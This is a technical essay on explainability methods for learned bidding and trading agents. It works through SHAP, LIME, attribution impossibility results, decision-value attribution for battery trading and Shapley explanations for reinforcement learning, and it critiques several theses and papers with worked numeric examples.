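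Tree SHAP can divide a surrogate tree's output among the inputs without sampling error, but that output may differ from the actual bid. Suppose the bidder offers 90 cents for a slot, its average bid is 50 cents and the tree predicts 58. The shares will add up to 8 cents, leaving 32 cents of the difference unexplained, and those 32 cents may be what the engineer wanted to understand. Comparing the tree's prediction with the actual bid quickly reveals such a gap. A close match doesn't prove the explanation is right, because a surrogate can reach the right number from the wrong inputs when the inputs are correlated, as with the two price forecasts that always agreed. Jain's tests avoided this problem because their inputs were independent.

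Surrogates may also fit one bidder much better than another. Jain trained 12 bidders in the same market, and with 20 inputs the forest's R² ranged from 0.452 to 0.657. A firm that runs several agents would have to check the surrogate's fit for each one.

### Agreement on the top inputs

Despite the poor fit, the surrogates and LIME agreed on which inputs mattered most. Jain averaged the sizes of the attributions over 200 bids, with all weights equal to 1 and four participants per auction. With four inputs, Tree SHAP on either surrogate and LIME on the bidder ranked all four in the same order. With 12 inputs, they agreed on the order of the top four, even though the tree's R² was only 0.347, but LIME ranked input 4 fifth while both surrogates ranked input 2 fifth.

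The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because a tree makes its most useful splits first, and so even a poor tree usually finds the inputs with the largest effects. The averages for the 12-input tests show what a poor tree misses.

| Input | Tree SHAP, decision tree | Tree SHAP, random forest | LIME on the bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ranked first) | 0.0593 | 0.0584 | 0.0770 |
| 1 (second) | 0.0537 | 0.0536 | 0.0750 |
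| 9 (third) | 0.0486 | 0.0478 | 0.0666 |
| 4 | 0.0170 | 0.0272 | 0.0448 |
| 6 (last) | 0.0016 | 0.0056 | 0.0154 |

LIME's numbers should be larger than SHAP's even if the methods agree perfectly. Without binning, LIME's value for every bid is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the input. SHAP's value is the effect of the input's actual distance from its average, which is typically 0.8 standard deviations for a normal distribution. For a linear bidder, LIME's average should therefore be 25 percent higher. With the package's default of four bins, the same calculation gives 33 percent.

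LIME's figures for the three strongest inputs are 30 to 40 percent above the decision tree's. Its figure is 2.6 times the tree's for the fourth input and almost ten times for the sixth. The tree has largely dropped the weaker inputs. Part of the gap may be noise in LIME, because averaging absolute values doesn't cancel random errors. A surrogate's top three can be trustworthy while its attributions for the minor inputs are close to worthless, which matters to an engineer asking about a minor input.

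Engineers can also learn little about any one bid from an average over 200 bids. Jain used LIME to examine two individual bids from a four-input bidder. The third input had the largest effect on the low bid, as in the overall ranking, but the second input had the largest effect on the high bid.

Explaining the surrogates was much faster. These are Jain's times for 200 bids with four participants per auction.

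| Method | 4 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP, decision tree | 0.12 s | 0.03 s |
| Fast Tree SHAP, random forest | 5.84 s | 18.15 s |
| Tree SHAP, random forest | 56.77 s | 233.90 s |
| LIME on the bidder | 319.54 s | 314.34 s |

Fast Tree SHAP computes the same values more quickly. LIME's time stays the same because it always draws 5,000 samples per bid. The timings exclude the work of collecting 50,000 bids and training the surrogates. They matter most to someone who has to explain thousands of bids a day. For a single odd bid, LIME's 1.6 seconds is fast enough, and the fastest method also had the worst fit.

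### What the t-tests compared

Jain also checked whether the methods agreed by using t-tests, which test whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a difference, and all of Jain's p-values were above that. Jain concludes that the methods' attributions are statistically indistinguishable and that their similarity was unlikely to be due to chance.

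The second claim doesn't follow, because a high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which can happen when the methods agree or when the test can't detect their disagreement.

The tests almost certainly used the signed attributions, judging by the sixth of the 12 inputs. Its attributions average 0.0016 in size for the decision tree and 0.0154 for LIME, yet the p-value is 0.998, as if the averages were practically identical. A test on the sizes couldn't produce that result. With 200 non-negative values and averages that far apart, the p-value can't exceed about 0.4, however the values are spread.

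For any roughly linear bidder with zero-centred inputs, signed attributions are positive for some bids and negative for others, so they average out near zero whether or not the explanation method is accurate. Reversing the sign of every LIME coefficient would make each explanation wrong, but the average would still be near zero and the test would still find no difference. Replacing the attributions with random numbers centred on zero would give the same result.

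A useful comparison would pair the attributions bid by bid, convert them to the same units, and report how often their signs agree and how large the typical gap is. An equivalence test could then check whether the gap is reliably below a tolerance set in advance, such as 10 percent of the average attribution. Jain's averages and rankings are better evidence of agreement than the p-values.

### Reversing the weights

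Both students also tested whether explanations show the direction of an effect. Chen reversed the signs of all eight weights and trained a new bidder. Jain changed some weights from positive to negative, for example from 1 to −1 for the first of four inputs. Both expected the attributions to reverse, so that low values of an input would raise the bid if high values had done so before, but this didn't happen. Chen treats this as a limitation of SHAP and suggests the effect of signs may be too complex for it. Jain concludes that the bidder is more intricate than a linear model.

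Neither conclusion holds up. Both theses describe set-ups in which the weight multiplies the input before the bidder receives it, but neither discusses the consequence. The inputs come from a normal distribution centred on zero, which is symmetrical, so multiplying by −4 produces the same distribution as multiplying by 4. The simulator then uses these weighted numbers to determine conversions. A bidder trained with reversed weights therefore receives the same kinds of slots, with the same chances of conversion, as before, so its explanations shouldn't change direction.

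Suppose a linear bidder raises its bid by 2 cents for each unit of a number x that it observes, where x is a random draw z multiplied by a weight of 3. The average of x is zero. If z is 1, then x is 3 and SHAP attributes +6 cents of the bid to x. With a weight of −3, the same draw gives x = −3 and an attribution of −6 cents.

| Weight | Draw z | Input x that the bidder sees | Share (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
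| 3 | 1 | 3 | +6 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −6 |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | +6 |

Positive values of x have positive shares with either weight. The theses plot the attributions against x, so their plots could not have shown a reversal even for a perfectly linear bidder and a perfect explanation. Plotting the same shares against the original draws z would have shown one. A correct explanation should therefore give the unchanged directions that Jain found.

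Chen also ran a version with draws between 0 and 1 and weights of either all 1 or all −1. These draws aren't centred on zero, so the weights do change the data, and the bidder's inputs range from 0 to 1 in one case and from −1 to 0 in the other. But θ is the same, so for any given advertisement a higher x still moves the chance of a conversion in the same direction. The bidder might choose different advertisements over the new range, which could alter the pattern in either direction, so this test has no clear correct answer either.

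The reversed run is also an unplanned test of how much the rankings vary by chance. Reversing the weights leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so Chen in effect trained the same bidder twice on different random draws, and any difference between the two rankings should be due to chance.

| Input | Size of weight | Rank, original signs | Rank, reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
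| 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The second input fell from second place to seventh, and the top input changed. The attributions also shrank, from roughly ±0.3 to less than ±0.1. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that retraining can change a bidder's explanations a great deal even when the market stays the same. Within a single training run, by contrast, Chen found that the SHAP values settled after about nine of the 50 iterations, so an engineer who watched only that run would have thought the ranking was stable.

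This also makes Chen's comparison of auction rules hard to interpret. The inputs ranked in much the same order for a bidder trained in second-price auctions as for one trained in first-price auctions, and the two bidders' average bids were similar (0.99 and 0.96). For one slot, however, the second-price bidder bid 0.27 and the first-price bidder bid 0.55. The similar rankings did not reveal this difference, which could come from the auction rule or from chance in training.

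### A test that an explanation could fail

A sound test would plant the answer in the bidder's rule, where the explanation method is supposed to find it, and leave the inputs alone. For example, five independent inputs could be normal draws with an average of zero, and the bid in cents could be

bid = 50 + 8x₁ − 4x₂ + 3x₃x₄.

The fifth input varies like the others, but the rule does not use it. The right answers for any bid can be calculated from the formula. The table uses a large sample of the same draws as the background, so the average bid is 50 cents. The bid to explain is 56 cents.

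| Input | Value | Correct SHAP share (cents) | Correct slope for LIME (cents per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | +8 | 8 |
| x₂ | 2 | −8 | −4 |
| x₃ | 1 | +3 | 6 |
| x₄ | 2 | +3 | 3 |
| x₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP and LIME have different correct answers, so each needs its own column. The zero for x₅ is now a real test because x₅ varies and the method has to find that the bid doesn't respond. Engineers can test the sign by changing x₂'s weight in the rule from −4 to +4 and keeping the same inputs. The share of x₂ must then go from −8 to +8 cents, so a method that reports only the size of an effect would fail.

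Existing simulators already contain bidders with written rules. Jain lists a truthful bidder among AuctionGym's options, which offers its estimate of what the slot is worth. *DynamAuction* (2026), a configurable simulator of repeated auctions, includes one that multiplies such an estimate by a fixed factor α between 0 and 1:

bid = max(0, α × estimated value).

Halving α halves every bid, so it must also halve every SHAP share if the background cases stay the same. This check works even if the estimate is too complicated to explain by hand, as long as the estimate is always the same for the same inputs.

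Written rules test the explanation method, but engineers want to explain learned bidders, which may not have learned the intended rule. The test therefore needs further stages:

1. Explain the written rule, with every coalition evaluated and the same saved background for every method. Any error here comes from the method or its settings.
2. Train a network to copy the rule, check its bids on new cases and explain it. The network's exact Shapley values are the target for the SHAP estimators, and small counterfactual runs are the target for LIME's slopes.
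3. Train several bidders by reward in a market with known θ's, using different seeds. Compare each explanation with that bidder's own exact values and counterfactual runs first, and only then with the market.

The order matters because a mismatch in the third stage has two possible causes. If an explanation matches the bidder's exact values but not the market's weights, the explanation is right and the bidder has learned something unexpected. If it doesn't match the exact values, the explanation is wrong. Chen's and Jain's tests compared explanations directly with the market's weights, so they couldn't distinguish between the two causes.

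Each stage also needs a control that should fail, such as the same attributions with their signs reversed or shuffled among the inputs. Reversed signs would have passed Jain's t-tests, so running that control would have revealed the problem before anyone drew conclusions from the p-values.

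## A blockchain bidder and the limits of inferring behaviour from attributions

Chen and Jain explained bidders in simulated ad auctions with planted input weights. *The Bidding Games*, first posted in October 2025, applies SHAP to an agent trained on records of real auctions, so there are no planted weights to check the attributions against. Seoev, Gremyachikh and colleagues (2025) use the attributions to support their claim that the agent adapts its bids to local market intensity. Attributions can't establish that claim, though it may be true.

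### Auctions that last a quarter of a second

Polygon is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. People can swap digital currencies on it through several automated exchanges. A large swap moves the price on one exchange away from the prices on the others, so whoever trades immediately afterwards can buy where the currency is cheap and sell where it is expensive, at very little risk. Firms called searchers watch for such swaps while they are pending, and an auction decides whose trade comes next.

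The auction stays open for about 250 milliseconds. It is a first-price auction with sealed bids, and searchers don't know how many rivals they face. The agent bids a percentage of what the opportunity is worth, so if it wins a $10 opportunity with a bid of 60 percent, it pays $6 and keeps $4.

The agent is a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs describe the route (the currencies and exchanges the trade would pass through), recent market conditions, and five auctions drawn at random from the last ten. Seoev and colleagues collected 223,356 opportunities from December 2024 to September 2025, removed the smallest, trained the agent on the older half and tested it on the newer. The agent earned 49 percent of the profit available to a bidder who always knew the highest rival bid and bid just above it. A version without the auction history won more auctions (40 percent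 against 35) but earned less (45 percent of the available profit).

A second test put the agent in the place of the most successful searcher (the leader). The agent captured 81 percent of the available profit and earned 43 percent more than the leader had. This result is hard to interpret. The next-highest bid is unknown in auctions that the leader won, so Seoev and colleagues set it just below the leader's bid. An agent that wins such an auction must pay about as much as the leader did or more, so the extra profit has to come from auctions that the leader lost. But Seoev and colleagues also write that the test covers only auctions that the leader won, even though they report a win rate of 54 percent for the leader. They acknowledge that both tests assume rivals would not have reacted to the new bidder. Three of the 11 authors work for MEV-X, a company in this business.

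### Two bids and a fixed formula

The SHAP analysis covers 1,000 test auctions for small and large opportunities. The most influential inputs are the winning bids in the five recent auctions and flags for the currencies on the route, but no single input dominates. Seoev and colleagues also show two bids, of 58 and 34 percent, that are driven by the same inputs, which push one bid up and the other down. Seoev and colleagues conclude from this that the agent adjusts to market intensity instead of applying a fixed heuristic.

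A fixed heuristic can produce the same picture. Suppose an invented agent bids, in percent of the opportunity's value,

bid = 16 + 0.5 × h + 10 × t,

where h is the winning bid in the last auction and t is 1 if the route includes a certain currency. In the background data h averages 50 and t is 1 half the time, so the average bid is 46.

| Auction | h | t | Bid | Share of h | Share of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
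| High bid | 64 | 1 | 58 | +7 | +5 |
| Low bid | 36 | 0 | 34 | −7 | −5 |

The shares change sign because both inputs are above average in one auction and below average in the other. This rule responds to the last winning bid, so it adapts in a weak sense, but it is still a simple formula that someone could have written by hand. Seoev and colleagues also don't state which background cases they used, so readers can't tell what average bid the shares are measured from.

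Inferring market intensity from winning bids is a separate problem. In Seoev and colleagues' data, complicated opportunities that involve several exchanges attract fewer bidders but higher bids. A run of high winning bids could therefore mean recent opportunities were complicated and competition was weak. The agent's inputs include the recent level of competition, which measures intensity more directly, but Seoev and colleagues don't name it among the leading inputs.

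They also conclude that the agent has learned to bid close to a theoretical equilibrium of about 80 percent. This is doubtful, because the bid they chose to represent high bids is 58 percent. A histogram of the agent's bids would show whether the conclusion is right, without any attributions.

### Counterfactual runs for the Polygon agent

Whether the agent adapts depends on what it would bid if its inputs changed. Anyone with the saved policy could find out as follows.

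1. Raise all five recent winning bids by five points, leave the route alone and count how often the bid rises across the 1,000 auctions. The five should move together because they are probably correlated, like the power plant's price forecasts.
2. Give the low-bid auction the history of the high-bid one. If history alone sets the bid, it should rise from 34 to 58 percent. If the route alone sets it, it should stay at 34. With the invented formula, it would rise to 48.
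3. Raise only the highest of the five winning bids. Seoev and colleagues call the agent a "quantile responder", which suggests that it follows some percentile of recent winning bids. An agent that follows the median would not react to this change, but one that follows the average would.
4. Fit a linear formula to the agent's bids. If the formula reproduces nearly all of them on new auctions, the agent is close to a fixed heuristic after all.
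5. Make rivals more likely to take part in the simulator and see whether the agent's bids rise over the next few auctions. This comes closest to testing the claim about market intensity.

The network has only about 17,000 parameters, so thousands of runs would take very little compute. The policy produces a probability distribution over bids, so engineers should compare the distributions' averages to keep chance out of the results. For the same reason, each pair of runs has to start from the same five past auctions.

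Seoev and colleagues also retrained the agent with more or less history. Profit fell by about 9 percent when it observed ten of the last 20 auctions, and by about 2 percent when it observed two of the last four. This is evidence of how much history helps an agent learn to bid profitably. But each retrained agent has its own policy, so the experiment doesn't show how the original agent responds when its inputs change.

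### Why a share can have any sign

The power plant's scarcity flag had a share of €20, although switching it off cut the bid by €30. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, even the sign was misleading. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2024, proves that attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

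The proof assumes that the explanation method has two of the properties that define Shapley values, efficiency (the shares sum to the output minus the average output) and linearity. It therefore covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the path from a reference case to the actual one. The proof also assumes a moderately rich family of possible models. Roughly, a model must be able to change its outputs far from the case being explained without changing them nearby, which neural networks can easily do.

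Suppose an engineer has a procedure for predicting from the shares whether the bid would rise or fall if an input increased slightly. The procedure has one success rate for agents whose bids would rise and another for agents whose bids would fall. In the worst case, the two rates add up to at most 100 percent, a total the engineer could also get by tossing a coin or always answering "rise".

To see why, suppose an agent's only input is the last winning bid, h. In the current auction h is 70, and in the background auctions it was 30 or 50, equally often.

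| Agent's response near h = 70 | Average bid over background | Bid at h = 70 | Share of h | Bid at h = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 46 | 58 | +12 | 59 |
| Flat | 46 | 58 | +12 | 58 |
| Falling | 46 | 58 | +12 | 57 |
| Rising, but with higher bids over the background | 70 | 58 | −12 | 59 |

With only one input, the share must equal the bid minus the average bid, so it doesn't depend on the agent's response near 70. The rising, flat and falling agents all have a share of +12, while two agents with identical responses near 70 have shares of +12 and −12.

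The same trick works with any number of inputs. We can add a part to any agent's bid that depends only on h and is zero whenever h is near its current value. The current bid and its response to small changes stay the same, but SHAP must subtract the added part's average over the background from h's share. By choosing the size and sign of the added part, we can give h any share we like.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result and report experiments on eight datasets, so their argument doesn't rest only on contrived models. The argument still leaves several ways to learn about behaviour. For a linear model, dividing a share by the input's distance from its average gives the slope. In any differentiable model, the slope at the actual case gives the effect of a tiny change, but not of a large one. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's weights don't have to sum to a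 particular total, but LIME's slopes can still have the wrong sign for the reasons described earlier.

The most practical option is to query the model directly. Once an engineer has defined the question precisely, repeated runs can answer it better than many more complex attribution methods. Eleven runs, with h at every whole number from 65 to 75, would show most of how the agent behaves in that range. If the bid can't change by more than 0.6 points for each point of h, then any bid between those runs is within 0.3 points of the bid at the nearest one. This works less well for open-ended questions. Trying 11 values for each of five inputs in every combination would take 161,051 runs, so the engineer first needs some idea of where to look.

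### Credit from a rule that was not in use

A learned bidder may switch between rules depending on the state of the market. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves that SHAP can then credit inputs that played no part in the actual output. The proof assumes independent inputs and exact calculations, so the misplaced credit cannot come from correlation or sampling error.

Suppose an agent observes whether the market is busy. When it is busy, the agent bids 10 + 0.6 × h. When it is quiet, the agent ignores h and bids 30 + 4 × the number of exchanges on the route. Half the background auctions are busy, h averages 50, and the inputs are independent. In a quiet auction with h at 90, the share of h is

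½ × ½ × 0.6 × (90 − 50) = 6 points.

One of the halves is the proportion of auctions that are busy, and the other is the proportion of orders in which h joins before the busy flag. In those orders, SHAP still fills in the flag from the background data, so half the time it runs the rule for busy markets. An engineer who acted on the 6 points by changing h would see no effect on the bid.

Amoukou and Brunel tested both methods on an artificial model that adds up one of two pairs of inputs, depending on the value of another input. Leaving out that switching input, they measured what share of the two inputs in use each method ranked in its top two. SHAP scored 41 percent and LIME 53 percent, while choosing two of the five remaining inputs at random would average 40 percent. Their own method, R-LOCO, scored 97 percent. It groups cases in which the same inputs matter, then measures how much the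 prediction error grows without each input. However, it gives every case in a group the same explanation, and its scores don't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction, so it couldn't be used to answer the question about the Polygon agent.

The 6 points for h are calculated correctly, because half the auctions in the background were busy. With only quiet auctions in the background, h's share drops to zero. Choosing the background this way solves the problem for an agent with a known switch, but a neural network may have thousands of unlabelled regions with different formulas. The theorem covers only box-shaped regions, which a network's regions generally are not, though Amoukou and Brunel argue that networks present the same difficulty.

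### Irrelevant inputs with the larger share

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a more sweeping objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They show that Shapley values can rank an input that is irrelevant to a particular output above one that is relevant to it. An input is relevant, in their sense, if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values, held fixed, guarantee the output.

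*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, restated here for a bidder. If a known rival is active, the agent bids 50 percent. If not, it bids 60 percent when the route includes a popular currency and 20 percent when it doesn't. In this auction, the rival is active and the route includes the currency, so the agent bids 50 percent. The rival's presence guarantees that bid, so the currency is irrelevant.

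| Inputs held at their present values | Average bid |
|---|---|
| none | 45 |
| rival | 50 |
| currency | 55 |
| both | 50 |

These averages treat all four combinations of the inputs as equally common. The rival adds 5 points if it is added first and subtracts 5 if it is added second, so its share is zero. The currency adds 10 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its share is +5. An engineer who ranked the inputs by share would investigate the currency, which is the wrong input. Removing the currency would leave the bid at 50, whereas removing the rival would raise it to 60.

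To address the concern that such examples are too artificial to matter, Létoffé and colleagues construct models with the same defect whose outputs vary continuously, and argue that models of any required smoothness can have it too. The objection that practical models might behave better is harder to dismiss. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that exact Shapley values are unrealistic to compute for the complex classifiers used in practice. This explains why evidence about those classifiers is lacking, but doesn't show that they have the defect.

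The examples use only one definition of Shapley values, which is another possible defence of SHAP. Another definition compares each auction with a single reference auction, but this doesn't reliably correct the ranking in the bidding example. If the reference has neither the rival nor the currency, the rival's share is 10 and the currency's is 20, so the currency still ranks first despite being irrelevant. If the reference has the currency but not the rival, the rival's share is −10 and the currency's is 0, which gives the ranking the critics want.

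*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) quotes a defence of SHAP based on its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025 and its contributions to discoveries published in leading journals. The paper rightly answers that popularity can't establish rigour. Discoveries confirmed by other means are better evidence, but they only support using SHAP to find ideas worth testing.

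A better reply is that relevance and Shapley values describe different things. Relevance concerns what guarantees this bid, while a SHAP share concerns how the bid came to differ from the average. A zero share for the rival is correct in the second sense, but people read it as "no importance", and the critique succeeds against that reading.

Relevance also has drawbacks when the output is a price. It requires a tolerance, because almost any input can move a bid slightly. With the earlier formula, 16 + 0.5 × h + 10 × t, the currency flag is relevant to the 58 percent bid if the tolerance is 9 points and irrelevant if it is 10. Relevance also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the bid.

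Létoffé and colleagues' replacement, nuSHAP, keeps Shapley's formula but gives a coalition a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with the rival, this gives the rival all the credit. They compared the top-ranked inputs under SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect match. They found essentially no correlation, which fits the handwritten digits, where the average was about 0, but not the iris flowers, where it was 0.84. All the models were classifiers, so nobody yet knows how far the two rankings would differ for bids.

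### Many shares at once

These counterexamples concern the shares for a single output, but an engineer usually has shares for many outputs. If the Polygon agent's policy were additive, meaning that each input contributed its own amount regardless of the others, SHAP with independent filling would recover those amounts exactly, apart from a constant. In the table for the invented formula, the share of h is +7 when h is 64 and −7 when h is 36, and a counterfactual run would give the same 14-point difference for that change in h. For an additive policy, plotting the share of h against h across 1,000 auctions would therefore trace the agent's true response.

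Such a plot would also separate the rising, flat and falling agents. At h = 70 they all have a share of +12, but at h = 72 their shares are +13, +12 and +11. Smoothness alone would not have separated them, because all three can keep their slopes within 0.6 points per point.

If the policy isn't additive, the plot often shows signs of it. For the agent that switches between busy and quiet markets, h's share differs between auctions with the same h, and the points fall on two lines with slopes of 0.45 and 0.15. Neither slope is right, since the actual responses are 0.6 and 0, but an engineer can infer from the gap between the lines that h interacts with another input. Sampling noise can also scatter the points.

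SHAP is therefore a reasonable way to choose which counterfactual runs to try first, particularly for an agent with dozens of inputs. It can miss an input whose effects cancel, like the rival's. To catch such inputs, an engineer can also change each input on its own, which takes only one extra run per input for each auction. Seoev and colleagues have already computed shares for 1,000 auctions. They could plot the shares of the recent winning bids against the bids themselves, separately for simple and complicated routes, then check the slopes by raising those winning bids five points and rerunning the agent.

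## Battery trading: explaining a forecast, a decision or the profit

The Polygon agent turns its inputs directly into a bid. Many battery trading systems instead work in two steps. A model forecasts prices, then an optimiser calculates when to charge and discharge. Each cycle loses some energy and wears the cells, so trading is profitable only if the gap between high and low prices (the spread) is wide enough. Suppose one such system trades only when the forecast spread exceeds €10 per megawatt-hour.

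Using SHAP to explain the forecast can mislead an operator who wants to know which reading affected the battery's decision. For example, an unusual temperature on Monday raises the forecast spread from €25 to €40, but the battery would have traded anyway. On Tuesday, an unusual wind speed raises the forecast spread from €9 to €11, and the battery trades when it would otherwise have stayed idle. SHAP attributes €15 to Monday's temperature and €2 to Tuesday's wind speed, even though only the wind speed changed what the battery did.

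### Dividing up the value of a decision

Decision-Value Attribution (DVA), which Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the Shapley formula but changes what a coalition is worth:

v(S) = U(d(S), y) − U(d(∅), y).

Here d(S) is the schedule the optimiser chooses when the forecast uses only the inputs in S, and d(∅) is the schedule it chooses for the average forecast. U is the profit from a schedule at prices y. The shares therefore add up to the profit the battery gains or loses by using the forecast with all inputs instead of the average forecast.

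The method has two versions, which differ only in y. Post-DVA uses the actual prices, so an analyst can run it only once those prices are known. Pre-DVA uses the model's own full forecast as if it were the truth, so it can be run before the trade.

Suppose the example battery's average forecast is a spread of €9. Today the wind speed adds €2 and the temperature adds €14, bringing the forecast to €25. Trading earns the spread minus €10.

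| Inputs used | Forecast spread (€) | Trade? | Profit if the spread is 25, as forecast (€) | Profit if it is 16 (€) | Profit if it is 6 (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wind | 11 | yes | 15 | 6 | −4 |
| temperature | 23 | yes | 15 | 6 | −4 |
| both | 25 | yes | 15 | 6 | −4 |
| **Share of each input** | 2 and 14 | | 7.50 | 3 | −2 |

Either input alone is enough to make the battery trade, so the two get equal credit for the decision, even though the temperature changed the forecast seven times as much as the other input did. In the last column, both inputs made the actual result worse, although they helped according to the forecast.

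If the optimiser maximises profit, pre-DVA shares can't add up to a loss, because the optimiser's schedule is by definition the best one for the full forecast. A positive pre-DVA share is therefore weak evidence that an input is useful.

DVA averages the forecasts over the background data, then runs the optimiser once on the result. If half the background forecasts were €4 and half were €14, the average would be €9 and the reference battery would stand idle, even though it would have traded in half of those cases. Running SHAP on the whole chain from weather to profit would average the profits instead and could give different shares from the same data.

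The calculation can also include features of the battery. For example, an upgrade might lower the invented battery's threshold from €10 to €5. The battery would then trade even on the average forecast, so neither weather reading would improve the decision. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues measure such interactions, which can show whether a firm would gain more from buying a better forecast or a better battery.

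### A battery in Southern California

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested DVA on day-ahead prices for Southern California from January 2023 to May 2026. They trained 25 tree-based forecasting models with different settings on the first two years of data. The models predict the next day's 24 prices from eight inputs: the day of the week and seven daily weather measurements at Los Angeles airport. An optimiser then schedules a four-hour battery. They computed the attributions on the following year of data and used the last 101 days for testing. Eight inputs form only 256 coalitions, so the shares are exact.

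The first comparison ranks the inputs by each method, adds them in that order and measures how quickly the value of the decision recovers. On a score where higher is better, DVA reached 0.63 and SHAP on the forecast 0.48. But removing one input at a time and recording the loss scored 0.60, with nine runs of the forecaster and optimiser instead of 256. With 30 test cases, the difference between 0.60 and 0.63 could easily be chance.

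A second comparison tests how well each method's shares predict the profit lost when inputs are missing. It is hardly fair to SHAP, because shares of a price forecast don't add up to a profit. SHAP's error was almost 1,000 times DVA's.

In 44 percent of cases, wind speed improved the decision according to the model's own forecast but reduced the actual profit. For the other inputs, the figure was between 17 and 30 percent. This alone doesn't prove that wind speed was harmful, because an input that always looked helpful but was equally likely to raise or lower the profit would have a figure of about 50 percent.

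Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested whether removing a harmful input would raise profit. For each model, they looked for inputs that had consistently reduced profit in the middle year and picked the one whose removal would have raised profit most. They found such an input for 23 of the 25 models, and for 22 of those it was wind speed. They then replaced that input with its background values, without retraining the model, and ran the battery on the last 101 days. Profit rose for 21 of the 23 models, by an average of $1.63 per megawatt-hour, or about 15 percent of the gap between the models' profit and what perfect foresight would have earned.

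The researchers also tried removing the input that reduced forecast accuracy the most. The typical forecast error was $1.67 lower than with the DVA-guided removal, but the battery earned $1.10 less. This is the best evidence in the study that an input's importance to the forecast can differ from its importance to the decision. A battery can still trade well on forecasts that are all $20 too high, as long as they show which hours will be cheap and which expensive.

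The 23 results are not independent confirmations, because all the models learned from the same data and were tested on the same 101 days. Forecasts made without the DVA-selected input were also more accurate than the full model's, so an ordinary accuracy check might have raised suspicions about wind speed too. The study values every schedule at the recorded prices, which is reasonable only for a battery too small to affect them.

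In a second case, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues used forecasts of emergency calls to place ambulances in Manhattan. With three locations and a two-kilometre radius, the optimiser chose the same places for more than 99 percent of the coalitions, although about 29 percent of demand was out of reach. SHAP would still divide the demand forecast into shares, but none of them would explain the placement.

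### When one trade rules out another

The California optimiser plans all 24 hours at once, while a learned agent usually decides hour by hour. A battery that sells all its charge at six o'clock has none left to sell at seven, so an engineer judging the first sale has to consider the return, which is the total reward from that moment on.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that earlier studies had applied Shapley values to learned agents without separating what the agent does from how well it does, and presented a framework, SVERL, to address this. The fuller version of SVERL, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), calculates three sets of shares, each with its own coalition value v(S).

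- **Behaviour.** v(S) is the average probability of the agent's action over the situations it visits in which the inputs in S have their present values. For an output such as a bid, the average bid replaces the probability.
- **Outcome.** v(S) is the expected return if the agent acts on the inputs in S alone whenever it is in the present situation, and on all its inputs everywhere else.
- **Prediction.** v(S) is the average estimate of the return over the situations that match the inputs in S. The estimate might come from the agent's critic network.

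All three use conditional filling by default, with the agent's own visits as the data.

Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally long. The sign at the second junction points left and gives the distance as 2 miles, and turning right there ends the trip in failure. Each move subtracts 1 point and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

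| | Value with neither input | Value with either or both | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, behaviour | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First junction, outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction, prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, behaviour | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second junction, outcome | 4 | 9 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second junction, prediction | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

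At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but doesn't affect the return. At the second, it affects both the turn and the return. The direction and the distance get equal shares because of the conditional filling.

A battery with one megawatt-hour left to sell can be in the same position. If the price is €80 at both six and seven o'clock, a forecast that makes the battery wait until seven affects its action but not its profit. If the price is €80 at six and €120 at seven, the battery earns €120 with the same forecast, compared with an average of €100 if it had no forecast and waited half the time. The forecast's outcome share is then €20.

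Explaining the critic's value estimate is a poor substitute for explaining the outcome, because it can give weight to features that don't affect the outcome and miss features that do. In one of the 2023 examples, an agent on a small grid always moves north, so hiding its position would never change its route or its return. SHAP on the value estimate still gives the vertical coordinate a share of −0.5 in the squares further from the goal. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is the same in every position and every share of that estimate is zero. Shares calculated for the outcome correctly identify the two opposing marks that the player has to block.

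A negative outcome share does not always mean that the agent would do better without that input. In a taxi simulation, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing the destination lowered the expected return before the taxi had picked up its passenger, because a taxi that knows the destination but not the passenger's location tends to set off too early. The agent in operation always knows both, so removing the destination from its inputs would not help. Because the negative share comes from coalitions that never occur in operation, an engineer should test the proposed change before acting on such a share.

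The outcome calculation evaluates policies that no firm has ever run, so it also needs a simulator, which relies on assumptions about rivals and prices.

### What the approximation costs

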